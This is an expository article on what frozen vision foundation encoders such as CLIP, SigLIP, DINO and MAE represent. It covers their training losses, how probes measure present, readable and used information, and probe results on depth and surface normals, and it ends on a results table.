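# What Vision Foundation Encoders Represent, and What Can Be Read Out of Them

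## Vision encoders, their outputs and the readers attached to them

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into vectors, which are lists of numbers that other software can compute with. A foundation encoder is a vision encoder trained once on a very large collection of images so that many later systems can build on it. Those systems often freeze the encoder, leaving its weights unchanged, and attach a reader, which turns the vectors into an answer such as a class label or a depth map. Well-known encoders include CLIP from OpenAI, SigLIP from Google and the DINO family from Meta.

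### One image through a vision transformer

Most of these encoders are vision transformers, a design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, adapted from language processing with as few changes as possible. For example, the encoder cuts a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 × 16 pixels. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. One learned matrix, the same for every patch, maps those values to a vector of 768 numbers in the Base size of the model, or 1,024 in Large. The encoder then adds a learned position embedding, which marks the patch's place in the grid, to produce a patch token. It also places a learned vector that corresponds to no part of the image, the summary token (papers write "class token" or CLS), before the 196 patch tokens, so the sequence has 197 entries.

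This sequence passes through 12 layers in Base and 24 in Large. Each layer first moves information between tokens by attention, then applies a small two-layer network (an MLP) to each token separately. Attention runs in several parallel heads, 12 per layer in Base. Each head computes a query, a key and a value vector from every token. To update one token, the head compares that token's query with the keys of all 197 tokens, uses the softmax function to convert the comparisons into positive weights that sum to one, and averages the values with those weights.

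Neither step overwrites the token. Each adds its result to the vector already there:

$$z'_\ell = z_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})), \qquad z_\ell = z'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell))$$

Here $z_\ell$ stands for the tokens after layer $\ell$, and LN (layer normalisation) brings each token to a standard scale before the computation. After all the layers, a token in a Base model is the sum of its starting vector, 144 contributions from attention heads and 12 from MLPs. Researchers can therefore ask how much a particular head contributed to the final vector. This is harder to work out because a last normalisation acts on the whole sum, and because a late head's contribution depends on the outputs of earlier heads.

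After the first layer, a patch token no longer describes its patch alone, because attention lets every token draw on the whole image. A token at a dog's ear may well carry information about the whole dog, or about the lawn behind it. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that the model uses two-dimensional layout almost only when cutting the image into patches, so it has to learn the spatial relations between patches from scratch.

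The global embedding is a single vector that represents the whole image. In the original design, it is the summary token after the last layer. SigLIP models instead compute it by pooling the patch tokens with learned weights.

### What each training objective rewards

The architecture determines where information can flow in an encoder. Encoders with the same architecture still differ a good deal, because the training loss determines which information they keep.

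Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images with text from the web. An image encoder and a text encoder each output one vector per input, scaled to length one. For a batch of $N$ pairs with image vectors $x_i$ and text vectors $y_i$, the contrastive loss is

$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

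The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right caption for image $i$ among all captions in the batch. The second is the probability of the right image for caption $i$. The scale $t$ is learned and capped at 100, and the batch held 32,768 pairs.

The CLIP loss rewards the encoder for keeping anything in an image that helps to pick its caption out of some 32,000 others, but puts little pressure on it to keep what web captions rarely mention. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) argue against text supervision on these grounds, saying that captions only approximate an image and that training on them may miss pixel-level detail. *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022) makes the more general point that contrastive training treats certain inputs as equivalent. Captions determine which ones in CLIP, while the designer's choice of distortions does so in image-only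 methods. The CLIP loss is also computed only from the global embedding, so individual patch tokens affect it only through what they contribute to that embedding.

SigLIP changes how the model compares pairs. In Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, every image meets every text in the batch as a separate yes-or-no question:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\log\sigma\big(s_{ij}\,(t\,x_i\cdot y_j+b)\big), \qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

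with $s_{ij}=1$ for a true pair and $-1$ otherwise. (The sign of $b$ follows the paper's pseudocode, which disagrees with its printed equation.) The learned bias $b$ starts at −10 because nearly all pairs are mismatches. For vectors at right angles the initial probability of a match is then about 0.00005, close to the true rate of one in 32,768 for a large batch. Compared with CLIP, the loss rewards a score that means something for one pair in isolation. As to what captions omit, it is as permissive as CLIP's.

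In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) partly filled that gap. They attached a text decoder to the patch tokens during training and had it write captions, draw boxes around described regions and describe the contents of given boxes. For the last 20% of training, they added image-only losses of the kind DINO introduced. Results about local detail in SigLIP therefore may not hold for SigLIP 2.

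DINO uses no text at all. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, train a student network to match a teacher whose weights are a slowly moving average of the student's own. The teacher receives two large crops of an image, the student also receives several small ones, and random colour changes and blur distort the crops. Each network ends in a projection head that outputs a probability distribution over $K$ learned categories without names. The loss is the cross-entropy

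$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K} P_{\text{teacher}}(x)_k\,\log P_{\text{student}}(x')_k$$

for two different crops $x$ and $x'$ of the same image. Both networks could satisfy it trivially by giving one constant answer, so the method subtracts a running mean from the teacher's outputs and sharpens them. What the loss rewards is whatever stays the same between a close-up of the dog's head and a view of the whole garden. Position in the frame and exact colour bring no benefit. But users discard the projection head and take the features before it, so the loss demands this invariance one step later than the place where a reader looks. A property that the loss ignores may still be in the vectors.

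Oquab and colleagues added a patch-level loss from the iBOT method. Training hides some patches from the student, which must predict the teacher's output for them. Because these targets are learned outputs, the student can predict them well without retaining raw texture. Another loss term spreads apart the vectors in a batch. They trained on 142 million curated images.

The patch loss's effect on local information depends on model size. Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, trained pairs of models with and without the patch loss at four sizes. In the two smaller sizes, the patch loss made it harder to match a patch to the same place in another view, while colour and texture stayed about as easy to recover. In the two larger sizes, matching was as good or better, but colour and texture became harder to recover from the last layer on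 all six measures the study used. The models were trained on ImageNet-1K, about 1.3 million photographs, so applying the result to the released DINOv2 models is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

With DINOv3, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, scaled the recipe to 6.7 billion parameters and ran into a related problem. Classification from the summary token kept improving throughout training, but segmentation from patch tokens declined after roughly 200,000 steps, and unrelated patches grew similar to one another. Their remedy, Gram anchoring, compares the student with an earlier snapshot of the model:

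$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}}=\left\lVert X_S X_S^{\top}-X_G X_G^{\top}\right\rVert_F^2$$

The rows of $X_S$ and $X_G$ are the patch tokens of the student and the snapshot, scaled to length one, so each product is a table of the similarities between all pairs of patches in an image. The loss preserves this table but otherwise lets the vectors move, so rotating them all together does not change the loss. Although it was applied only after a million steps, the loss brought large gains on patch-level tasks within 10,000 more. Weng and colleagues caution that preserving the order of patch similarities does not ensure that appearance can still be recovered.

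To train a masked autoencoder (MAE), He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, remove 75% of an image's patches, run the encoder on the rest, and train a small decoder to predict the missing pixel values. The loss is the mean squared error on the hidden patches, and users discard the decoder after training. This loss rewards any information that helps predict appearance from context, but not sorting images into kinds or gathering their content into one summary vector.

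A linear classifier on frozen MAE features (Large size) reaches 73.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 84.9% when the encoder is fine-tuned too. With a decoder of one block instead of eight, the linear classifier's accuracy falls to 65.5%, while fine-tuned accuracy hardly changes, at 84.8%. Kaiming He and colleagues suggest that the last layers of an autoencoder specialise in reconstruction, and that a deeper decoder leaves less of that work to the encoder.

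### Reading a frozen encoder

The simplest reader is a small trained head. A linear probe computes class scores $Wv+c$ from a vector $v$, and training adjusts only $W$ and $c$. It classifies images when applied to the global embedding and produces a coarse segmentation when applied to each patch token. Siméoni and colleagues used such segmentations to track the decline of their patch tokens. When the information is spread across many patch tokens, as in MAE, a linear probe on one summary vector underestimates what the encoder represents. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) studies the usual remedy, the attentive probe, which learns a query vector $q$, weights each patch token $v_i$ by the softmax of $q\cdot v_i$, and classifies the weighted average. In practice, such probes use several queries at once.

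CLIP and SigLIP allow a reader that needs no labelled images, because their text encoders output vectors in the same space. The comparison uses cosine similarity,

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Suppose, with invented but typical numbers, that the dog photograph has a similarity of 0.28 with "a photo of a dog" and 0.25 with "a photo of a cat". With the scale $t$ at 100 the scores are 28 and 25, and the softmax gives

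$$P(\text{dog})=\frac{e^{28}}{e^{28}+e^{25}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-3}}\approx 0.95$$

This is zero-shot classification. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between the scores, so similarities of 0.08 and 0.05 would give the same 95%. Adding "a photo of a fox" with a similarity of 0.29 would lower the dog's probability to about 27%, even though the image and its vector are unchanged. SigLIP's scores could in principle be used to reject every caption, but as *BiCLIP* (2026) notes, users typically put them through a softmax over the candidate classes as well, and the bias $b$ then cancels.

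Radford and colleagues describe the zero-shot procedure as a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder. With one caption for "dog" and one for "cat", the decision depends only on $x\cdot(y_{\text{dog}}-y_{\text{cat}})$, so any part of the image vector perpendicular to that difference has no effect on the answer. On most of their datasets, zero-shot accuracy was 10 to 25 points below that of a linear classifier trained on the same CLIP features. Changing the captions while keeping the encoder fixed also affected accuracy. On ImageNet, the template "A photo of a {label}." added 1.3 points over the bare class name, and averaging the text vectors of 80 templates added another 3.5 points.

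The largest reader is a language model, and an encoder combined with one is called a vision-language model (VLM). In the basic layout, the encoder turns the image into patch tokens (256 of them for a SigLIP 2 model at its standard resolution), and a connecting layer maps each one to the width of the language model's word vectors. The language model receives these in one sequence with the words of the question and produces its answer word by word. It can combine the patch tokens in far more complicated ways than a probe can. It also contains knowledge from its own training, so a VLM may answer "yellow" to a question about a banana with little help from the image. A right answer is therefore weaker evidence about the encoder than a linear probe's success would be. Some developers continue training the encoder inside the VLM, in which case findings about the encoder's released weights may no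 longer apply.

### Encoders in use in 2026

Papers from 2026 give a fair but unsystematic picture of which encoders people use. DINOv3 is a standard general-purpose backbone. *UltraBench 2* (2026) includes four of its smaller versions as baselines for medical ultrasound, and *GramLoop* (2026) works on a frozen DINOv3 with an unchanged task head. DINOv3's training recipe is also used to train new encoders; *HERO* (2026) trains one for cancer histology with the DINO, iBOT and Gram losses. The older DINOv2 is still used in other systems, including the depth estimator Depth Anything V2 and the VLM Cambrian-1. Weng and colleagues cite both systems as reasons to study what these training objectives preserve. For work that combines text and images, CLIP and the SigLIP models remain the usual reference points, and Tschannen and colleagues name feature extraction for VLMs as one of SigLIP 2's core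 purposes. MAE is included here mostly as a contrast, because its features are informative but hard for simple readers to use.

Suppose the dog in the photograph wears a red collar. We can ask whether the encoder's vectors contain the collar's colour, whether a given reader (such as a linear probe or the caption "a dog with a red collar") can extract it, and whether it affects the answer the system produces.

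## Information that is present, readable or used

Each part of the question about the red collar corresponds to a different quantity. Let $X$ be a randomly drawn image, $R$ the vectors an encoder computes from it, and $Y$ a property of the scene, such as whether the dog's collar is red or blue.

### Definitions

Presence is mutual information, a measure that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948:

$$I(R;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid R),\qquad H(Y)=-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

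The entropy $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the vectors, and $H(Y\mid R)$ is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing them. If half of all collars are red and half are blue, $H(Y)$ is 1 bit, and vectors that always determine the colour carry that whole bit. The definition assumes an observer who knows the true probabilities and can compute anything.

An encoder does not help the ideal observer. The data processing inequality states that $I(f(X);Y)\le I(X;Y)$ for any function $f$. An encoder is a function of the pixels, so its vectors cannot contain more information about the scene than the pixels do. Training stores a good deal of knowledge about dogs and collars in the weights, but the ideal observer already has that knowledge.

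The encoder usually loses little information. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that if a language model never gives two different sentences the same vectors, the vectors contain exactly as much information about any property as the sentences do. Something similar holds for images. A 224 × 224 photograph with 8-bit colour takes up about 1.2 million bits, while the 197 tokens of a Base model, stored as 32-bit numbers, take up about 4.8 million. The summary token alone has only about 25,000 bits, so some distinct images must share one, though two photographs in a real dataset hardly ever would. Showing that information is present in this sense is not much of a finding, because its presence is almost guaranteed.

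Readability brings in the reader. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, fix a family $\mathcal V$ of allowed readers, for instance all linear probes, and define usable information as

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid R),\qquad H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid R)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[R](Y)\big]$$

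Here $f[R](Y)$ is the probability that reader $f$ assigns to the true answer given $R$, and the infimum is the lowest average loss that readers in the family can approach. $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the same quantity for readers that do not use $R$. Usable information is never negative because the family must include such readers. When $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. For a smaller family, computation on $R$ can increase usable information, so the data processing inequality no longer holds.

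To estimate usable information in practice, a researcher trains a probe and measures its average log loss on new images. If a probe for the balanced red-or-blue question has a loss of 0.3 bits per image, the estimate is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 bits. For a continuous property such as depth, Xu and colleagues show that when the probes are linear with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, the usable information equals the fraction of variance that linear regression explains, times the variance of the property.

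Whether information is used depends on the system that receives the vectors, which may be the encoder's later layers, a linear head or a language model. That system uses the information about $Y$ in $R$ if its behaviour changes when someone alters that information and leaves the rest of $R$ alone. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) include use in their definition of neural representation. For them, a pattern of activity represents something only if its function is to convey information about that thing to downstream regions, which use the information to produce successful behaviour.

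### The XOR example

Suppose two dogs sit side by side, each wearing a red or blue collar. Let $A$ be 1 if the left dog's collar is red and 0 if it is blue, and define $B$ the same way for the right dog. $A$ and $B$ are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The representation is $R=(A,B)$, and the property $Y$ is whether the collars differ, written $A$ xor $B$.

$H(Y)$ is 1 bit and $R$ settles $Y$ completely, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A linear probe computes a score $s=w_1A+w_2B+c$ and turns it into a probability of "different" with the sigmoid function. Write $\varphi(u)=\log_2(1+e^{u})$ for the cost in bits of a score $u$ when the collars match; when they differ, the cost is $\varphi(-u)$. Since $s$ is linear, $s_{00}+s_{11}=s_{01}+s_{10}$ whatever the weights. And since $\varphi$ is convex, the average cost over the four equally likely cases satisfies

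$$\tfrac14\big[\varphi(s_{00})+\varphi(s_{11})+\varphi(-s_{01})+\varphi(-s_{10})\big]\;\ge\;\varphi\!\left(\tfrac{s_{00}+s_{11}-s_{01}-s_{10}}{4}\right)=\varphi(0)=1$$

The best linear probe does no better than calling every case fifty-fifty, so linear usable information is 0. (Accuracy gives a different impression. A straight line can put three of the four cases on the right side, so a linear classifier tuned for accuracy alone would score 75% here.)

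Adding a third coordinate, the product $AB$, does not change what information is present, because $AB$ is a function of $A$ and $B$. But $Y=A+B-2AB$ is linear in the three coordinates. A probe with the score $k(A+B-2AB-\tfrac12)$ has a log loss of $\log_2(1+e^{-k/2})$ bits in every case. This loss goes to zero as $k$ grows, so linear usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit. A single rectified unit in a network could supply the extra coordinate, since $\max(0,A+B-1)=AB$ when $A$ and $B$ are bits.

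### Pixels, ciphertext and untrained networks

Raw pixels have at least as much mutual information with the scene as any encoder's output. They contain little linearly usable information about whether a dog is present, because no fixed weighting of pixel values tracks dogs across poses and backgrounds. A linear readout can recover average brightness perfectly from pixels, but may well do worse from an encoder that learned to ignore lighting. A vision system also uses the pixels, since everything it does with a photograph depends on them.

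Encryption pulls presence and readability much further apart. Xu and colleagues consider a message encrypted with RSA, where an observer with the public key and unlimited computing power could recover the original. The ciphertext therefore has the same mutual information with any label as the plain text, while its usable information for a realistic reader is about zero. Decryption creates usable information, and the same goes for an encrypted image. (The cipher matters. With a one-time pad, whose secret random key is as long as the message, the ciphertext has no mutual information with the image at all.)

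Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same fixed order makes the images just as unrecognizable to a person, but a linear probe can still recover the same information, because its weights can be shuffled to match. In general, applying an invertible linear map to $R$ doesn't change what linear probes can recover from it.

A probe's score is evidence of what training contributed only to the extent that it exceeds the score on an untrained copy of the same architecture. Random weights can keep most of the input's information, and their nonlinear mixtures may make some properties linearly readable by chance. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) compared the two trained layers of ELMo, a recurrent language model, with an untrained recurrent network that ran on ELMo's word vectors. A linear probe for parts of speech reached 97.2% and 96.6% on the trained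 layers and 96.3% on the untrained network. Training made a clearer difference to predicting which word each word attaches to in the grammar of the sentence, where a similarly simple probe reached 89.7% and 84.5% on the trained layers and 79.9% on the untrained network. The word vectors had themselves been trained, which somewhat raises the untrained network's scores. But *Probing Graph Representations* (Akhondzadeh, Lingam and Bojchevski, 2023) also found that randomly initialised networks for molecules encoded as much about certain properties as pretrained ones.

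A definition of use has to mention behaviour, because altering the third layer of an untrained network changes its last layer even though no task depends on that change.

### From a successful probe to a representation

Papers often move from "a probe predicts the property" to "the network represents the property" in one step. Written out, the argument has several:

1. A probe trained on frozen vectors predicts the property on new images.
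2. Its success comes from the vectors, and not from what the probe learned for itself.
3. It reads the property, and not something simpler that tends to accompany it.
4. The network, or whatever reads its vectors, relies on the same information.
5. So the network represents the property.

The measurement at the start is rarely in dispute. The trouble lies between it and the conclusion.

### The probe may do the work

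If a representation loses nothing, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task on top of it. Hewitt and Liang proposed the control task as a check. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same 45 parts of speech, so that every occurrence of "dog" might count as a preposition. The assignment has no logic to it, so a probe can do well only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On ELMo's first layer, Hewitt and Liang found:

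| Probe for parts of speech | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Same, with dropout of 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe scored a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real task, but more than twenty points higher on the meaningless task, which measures memorisation. Dropout, then the usual way to restrain a probe, did not help limit memorisation, but a very small hidden layer did, and so did less training data. The linear probe still scored 71.2% on the meaningless task, although people tend to think linear probes are too weak to memorise much.

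Selectivity is still the standard check. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the control as assigning random labels to inputs, but omits that each label must be attached to something that recurs across examples. If each example got its own random label, no probe could beat chance on new data, and every accurate probe would look selective.

One way to check a probe is to assign random labels according to a feature it could exploit. For words, that feature is the word itself, but for images the choice is less obvious, and a study of language models is a good guide. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a chain of reasoning succeed when researchers transplant them. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting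 position alone. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, with average margins of 0.284 and 0.263 for two models on a ranking score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes on image patches could exploit position too. Sky is mostly at the top of photographs, so a probe for sky could do fairly well using only the position embedding. Training a probe to predict a random label for each of the 196 grid positions would show how easily it can exploit position.

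*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticises control tasks. Its prompting-based probe reaches 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. That gives it the lowest selectivity of the probes compared, although another test in the same paper points the opposite way. The paper argues that control-task accuracy still depends on the representation, even though the labels are random. This is at least partly right, because memorising a tag for each word requires reading the word's identity from the vectors, and some vectors make that easier than others. Hewitt and Liang rely on this when they compare layers. ELMo's second layer is 0.6 points less accurate than the first but 5.4 points more selective, and they suggest that word identity is harder to extract there. Selectivity is therefore a fair way to compare probes on the same vectors, but it is harder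 to interpret when the vectors differ.

Pimentel and colleagues object to the question itself. Whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task is, in their view, a false dichotomy. Any probe $q$ gives a lower bound on mutual information,

$$I(R;Y)\;\ge\;H(Y)-H_q(Y\mid R)$$

where $H_q$ is the probe's average cost. The best probe gives the tightest bound, so researchers should use the most powerful one they can. This follows if mutual information is what they want to know. But the vectors and the raw input have the same amount of it, as Pimentel and colleagues themselves stress, and they go on to doubt whether probing makes sense at all. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, draw the more useful conclusion that mutual information was the wrong target. If the target is usable information, then learning to predict $Y$ from $R$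 with a reader in $\mathcal V$ is simply what readability means. What remains of the worry is whether $\mathcal V$ is so flexible that readability collapses into presence, and control tasks are a decent way to check that.

### The property may follow from a simpler one

Suppose half the photographs in a test set show pet dogs, 90% of them wearing collars, and the other half show wolves, 10% of them wearing tracking collars. A probe that reads only the species can predict whether an animal is wearing a collar with 90% accuracy, and recovers 0.53 of the 1 bit of information in the collar label, without detecting any collars.

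The obvious remedy is to probe a baseline $B$ (here, the species) separately and subtract its score. Hewitt and colleagues point out a flaw. Vectors that encode exactly what the baseline leaves open, such as which few dogs lack collars and which few wolves have them, may score lower than the baseline and so appear to contain less than nothing. In conditional probing, one probe receives $B$ and $R$ side by side, another receives $B$ with zeros in place of $R$, and the difference in their performance estimates

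$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to Y\mid B)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B,R)$$

Vectors that hold only the species now score zero, and vectors that hold only the exceptions get full credit for them.

Using conditioning instead of subtraction can change a conclusion about where information sits in a network. ELMo's two layers have 0.20 and 0.16 bits of information about parts of speech beyond the word vectors when measured by subtraction, and 0.22 and 0.20 bits when measured by conditioning. About half of the apparent decline was therefore a loss of what the word alone supplies. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer transformer, part-of-speech information also lasted into much deeper layers under conditioning than under subtraction. Conditioning made no difference for names of people and places or for sentiment. Pimentel and colleagues, who used subtraction, found that BERT's vectors beat a word-identity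 baseline for parts of speech in only five of eleven languages, and concluded that the task is not very informative to probe.

Conditioning removes only the shortcuts that someone thought of, and only as far as readers in $\mathcal V$ can extract them from $B$. Akhondzadeh and colleagues instead change the input. They delete one chemical group from a molecule, keep everything else as similar as possible, and look at how the vector moves. In their example, deleting an amide group moved the vectors of different molecules in nearly the same direction. The equivalent test for the collar would be to edit it out of the photograph and see how the vector moves.

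### Decodable need not mean used

Neuroscientists have a similar dispute. They train classifiers on recordings of brain activity, often fMRI scans, whose smallest units (voxels) are coarser than the structures that code for visual features. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) coined the name "decoder's dictum" for the inference that if a classifier can decode information from brain activity, there is strong evidence that the activity represents it. In their reconstruction, supporters of the dictum argue that decoding shows the information is latent in the activity, and that a neural code must be decodable by something to count as a code. Supporters also take a representation to be a state that carries information in a format the brain can use, and hold that a linear classifier combines its inputs enough like neurons do to stand in for the brain's own decoding.

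"Decoding the Brain" argues that decoding information from brain activity does not show that the brain uses that information. Linear classifiers are "informationally greedy", meaning that they exploit whatever differs between two conditions, whether or not the brain does. In one study the paper cites, classifiers decoded visual motion with 86% accuracy from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, but with 65% accuracy from V5/MT+, the area that specialises in motion. The difference appears to come from a bias in how V1 responds, which has little to do with how the brain encodes motion.

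That example also counts against the suggestion that the dictum holds for whichever region decodes best. A better test is whether decoding predicts behaviour. In another study, classifiers could decode a shape's category from two brain areas, but only one area's decoding depended on whether the person had answered correctly. Ritchie and colleagues accept this as evidence but not as sufficient, because an area may carry information that correlates with behaviour while the brain uses a reformatted copy elsewhere. They prefer tests in which a psychological model predicts behaviour from the structure of the activity. For example, people respond faster when an activity pattern lies further from the classifier's boundary. Gessell, Geib and De Brigard, in *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, also reject the inference from decoding to representation, on four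 conceptual grounds.

Only some of these problems with decoding from the brain apply to vision encoders. Researchers can record every coordinate of an artificial network exactly, so there are no voxel artefacts. The next layer of a transformer also begins with linear maps of the token (after normalisation), so a linear probe is a better stand-in for that layer than for later processing in the brain. But a probe shows only that some set of weights could extract the information, not that the next layer's weights do. As in neuroscience, a probe can also pick up too much, since one that combines 768 coordinates can find directions that no later computation uses. At the encoder's output, which information is used depends on what is attached to it. A zero-shot classifier, for example, does not use much of the information that a linear probe can read. Unlike neuroscientists, people who study encoders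 can easily change the vectors and see what happens, so they have less excuse for relying on a probe to claim that information is used.

### From a failed probe to absence

The argument in the other direction looks simpler, and has more holes:

1. A probe trained on the vectors predicts the property no better than chance.
2. Its training came close to the best reader in its family.
3. If that family fails, every reader fails.
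4. The researcher probed all the vectors that might hold the property.
5. So the information is absent.

Probes are often trained on too little data to reach their best performance. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, measure the information available to an agent that starts with some beliefs and has seen $N$ examples. This quantity can be negative. Suppose two fair coin flips are independent, but an agent with no data believes, with probability 2/3, that they match. Its expected log loss in predicting the second flip is 1 bit without seeing the first and about 1.08 bits after seeing it. In their experiments with very little data, BERT's high-dimensional vectors made less information available than a simple table of frequencies did, because the probe overfitted. As $N$ grows, the quantity approaches usable information, under some technical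 conditions. If a probe fails with 500 labelled images while its learning curve is still rising, the failure is therefore only weak evidence that the encoder's features lack usable information about the labels.

When one family of probes fails to read a property, another kind of reader may still succeed. Linear probes fail completely on XOR, for example, even though the information is fully present. The researcher may also have probed the wrong place, since a property can be present in the patch tokens but lost when they are averaged for the probe. Measurement can fail too. Ritchie and colleagues describe a study of macaques in which fMRI decoding found no trace of face identity in certain face-selective areas, although recordings from single neurons showed that those areas represent it strongly.

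If the same probe, with the same amount of data, reads the property from a different encoder, its failure here supports the weaker conclusion that readers of this kind cannot get at the property in this encoder's vectors. That may be all that matters to someone choosing an encoder to go with such a reader. Showing that the property is absent takes a different kind of evidence, because a probe can give a lower bound on mutual information but never an upper bound. That evidence usually comes from how the system is built. Akhondzadeh and colleagues mention graph networks whose design provably prevents them from telling certain pairs of graphs apart, so no training could put the distinction into their vectors. Resizing can have the same effect on images. If two photographs differ only in the writing on the collar's tag and become identical when resized to 224 × 224 pixels, then by the data processing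 inequality no reader of the encoder's vectors can tell them apart.

### Linear probes, for and against

Linear probes are useful mainly because their success is easy to interpret. If one succeeds, a flat boundary in the vector space separates the images that have the property from those that don't. Akhondzadeh and colleagues use linear probes for this reason, while acknowledging their limits. Linear probes also did best on selectivity in Hewitt and Liang's tests. They are easier to estimate reliably, since the error bound that Xu and colleagues prove grows with the complexity of the probe family. They also resemble many of the ways people use frozen encoders, including zero-shot classification.

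One argument against linear probes is that a network with attention and MLP layers need not keep its information in linear form. On grammatical attachments, a two-layer probe reached 93.9% and a simpler one 89.0%, and a gap of about two points remained after Hewitt and Liang tuned both for selectivity. Some of that gap probably reflects structure that the simpler probe cannot capture. Linear probes can also be quite powerful, judging by the 71.2% on random tags and the motion signals in V1, so restricting a probe to linear functions does not guarantee that its result is about the network.

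Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of $\mathcal V$ as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property, and do not name any one family as correct. A linear probe, for example, tests the hypothesis that a property lies along directions in the space, and a failure refutes only that hypothesis. The choice of probe should therefore depend on the claim. Showing that a property is easy to read requires the simplest probe that works, with an untrained network for comparison, while showing that it is out of reach requires the strongest probes available and plenty of data. To choose an encoder for a given reader, the best probe is one that resembles that reader. A linear probe may be a poor predictor of what a language model can extract from the same patch tokens.

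## What probes have found about geometry, matching and camera traces

The losses used to train CLIP, DINO and MAE don't include distance, although a photograph constrains it fairly well. People can usually tell from one picture which part of a lawn is near and which way a wall faces. *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (El Banani, Raj et al., 2024) tested whether probes can recover the same facts from the vectors of frozen encoders. Later studies have built on its results and contradicted some of them.

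The comparison covered ten models, mostly at Base size. Five were CLIP, SigLIP, MAE, DINO and DINOv2. The others were iBOT, the source of DINOv2's patch loss; DeiT III, a transformer trained to classify labelled images; Segment Anything (SAM), trained to outline objects; MiDaS, trained to estimate depth; and the image generator Stable Diffusion.

### Depth and orientation from one image

A probe had to estimate the depth and the surface normal (the direction perpendicular to the visible surface) at every pixel. The two datasets were NYUv2, which consists of indoor scenes recorded with a depth camera, and NAVI, which has 36 objects photographed in many poses and places, with an accurate 3D model aligned to each photograph.

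El Banani and colleagues rejected the usual linear probe. They argue that linear separability is desirable and expected for object categories, but that it is unclear why an encoder should represent 3D properties linearly. For example, an encoder might represent the logarithm of distance along some direction, and a linear probe for distance in metres would then understate how well it represents distance. The information could also be in an earlier layer or spread over several. They therefore used a small convolutional network that combines the outputs of several layers (6, 9 and 12 in a Base transformer). For depth, the network assigns a probability $p_k$ to each of 256 equal bins between 0 and 10 metres and predicts the weighted average of the bin centres, $\hat d=\sum_k p_k c_k$. On NAVI, probes trained on metric depth tended to predict an object's average distance and miss its shape, so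 the researchers rescaled each object's depth to run from 0 at the nearest point to 1 at the farthest.

The errors below are root-mean-square errors from the paper's appendix, so lower is better. MiDaS is the one Large model among them.

| Model | NYUv2 depth (m) | NAVI depth (0–1) | NYUv2 normals (°) | NAVI normals (°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.331 | 0.076 | 22.4 | 25.3 |
| DeiT III | 0.424 | 0.096 | 29.4 | 32.5 |
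| iBOT | 0.464 | 0.103 | 26.9 | 28.3 |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.480 | 0.109 | 24.7 | 27.9 |
| DINO | 0.507 | 0.104 | 28.4 | 28.8 |
| MiDaS | 0.530 | 0.100 | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| SAM | 0.567 | 0.121 | 26.9 | 29.0 |
| MAE | 0.660 | 0.157 | 30.3 | 32.1 |
| SigLIP | 0.719 | 0.157 | 35.0 | 36.7 |
| CLIP | 0.945 | 0.199 | 35.3 | 39.6 |

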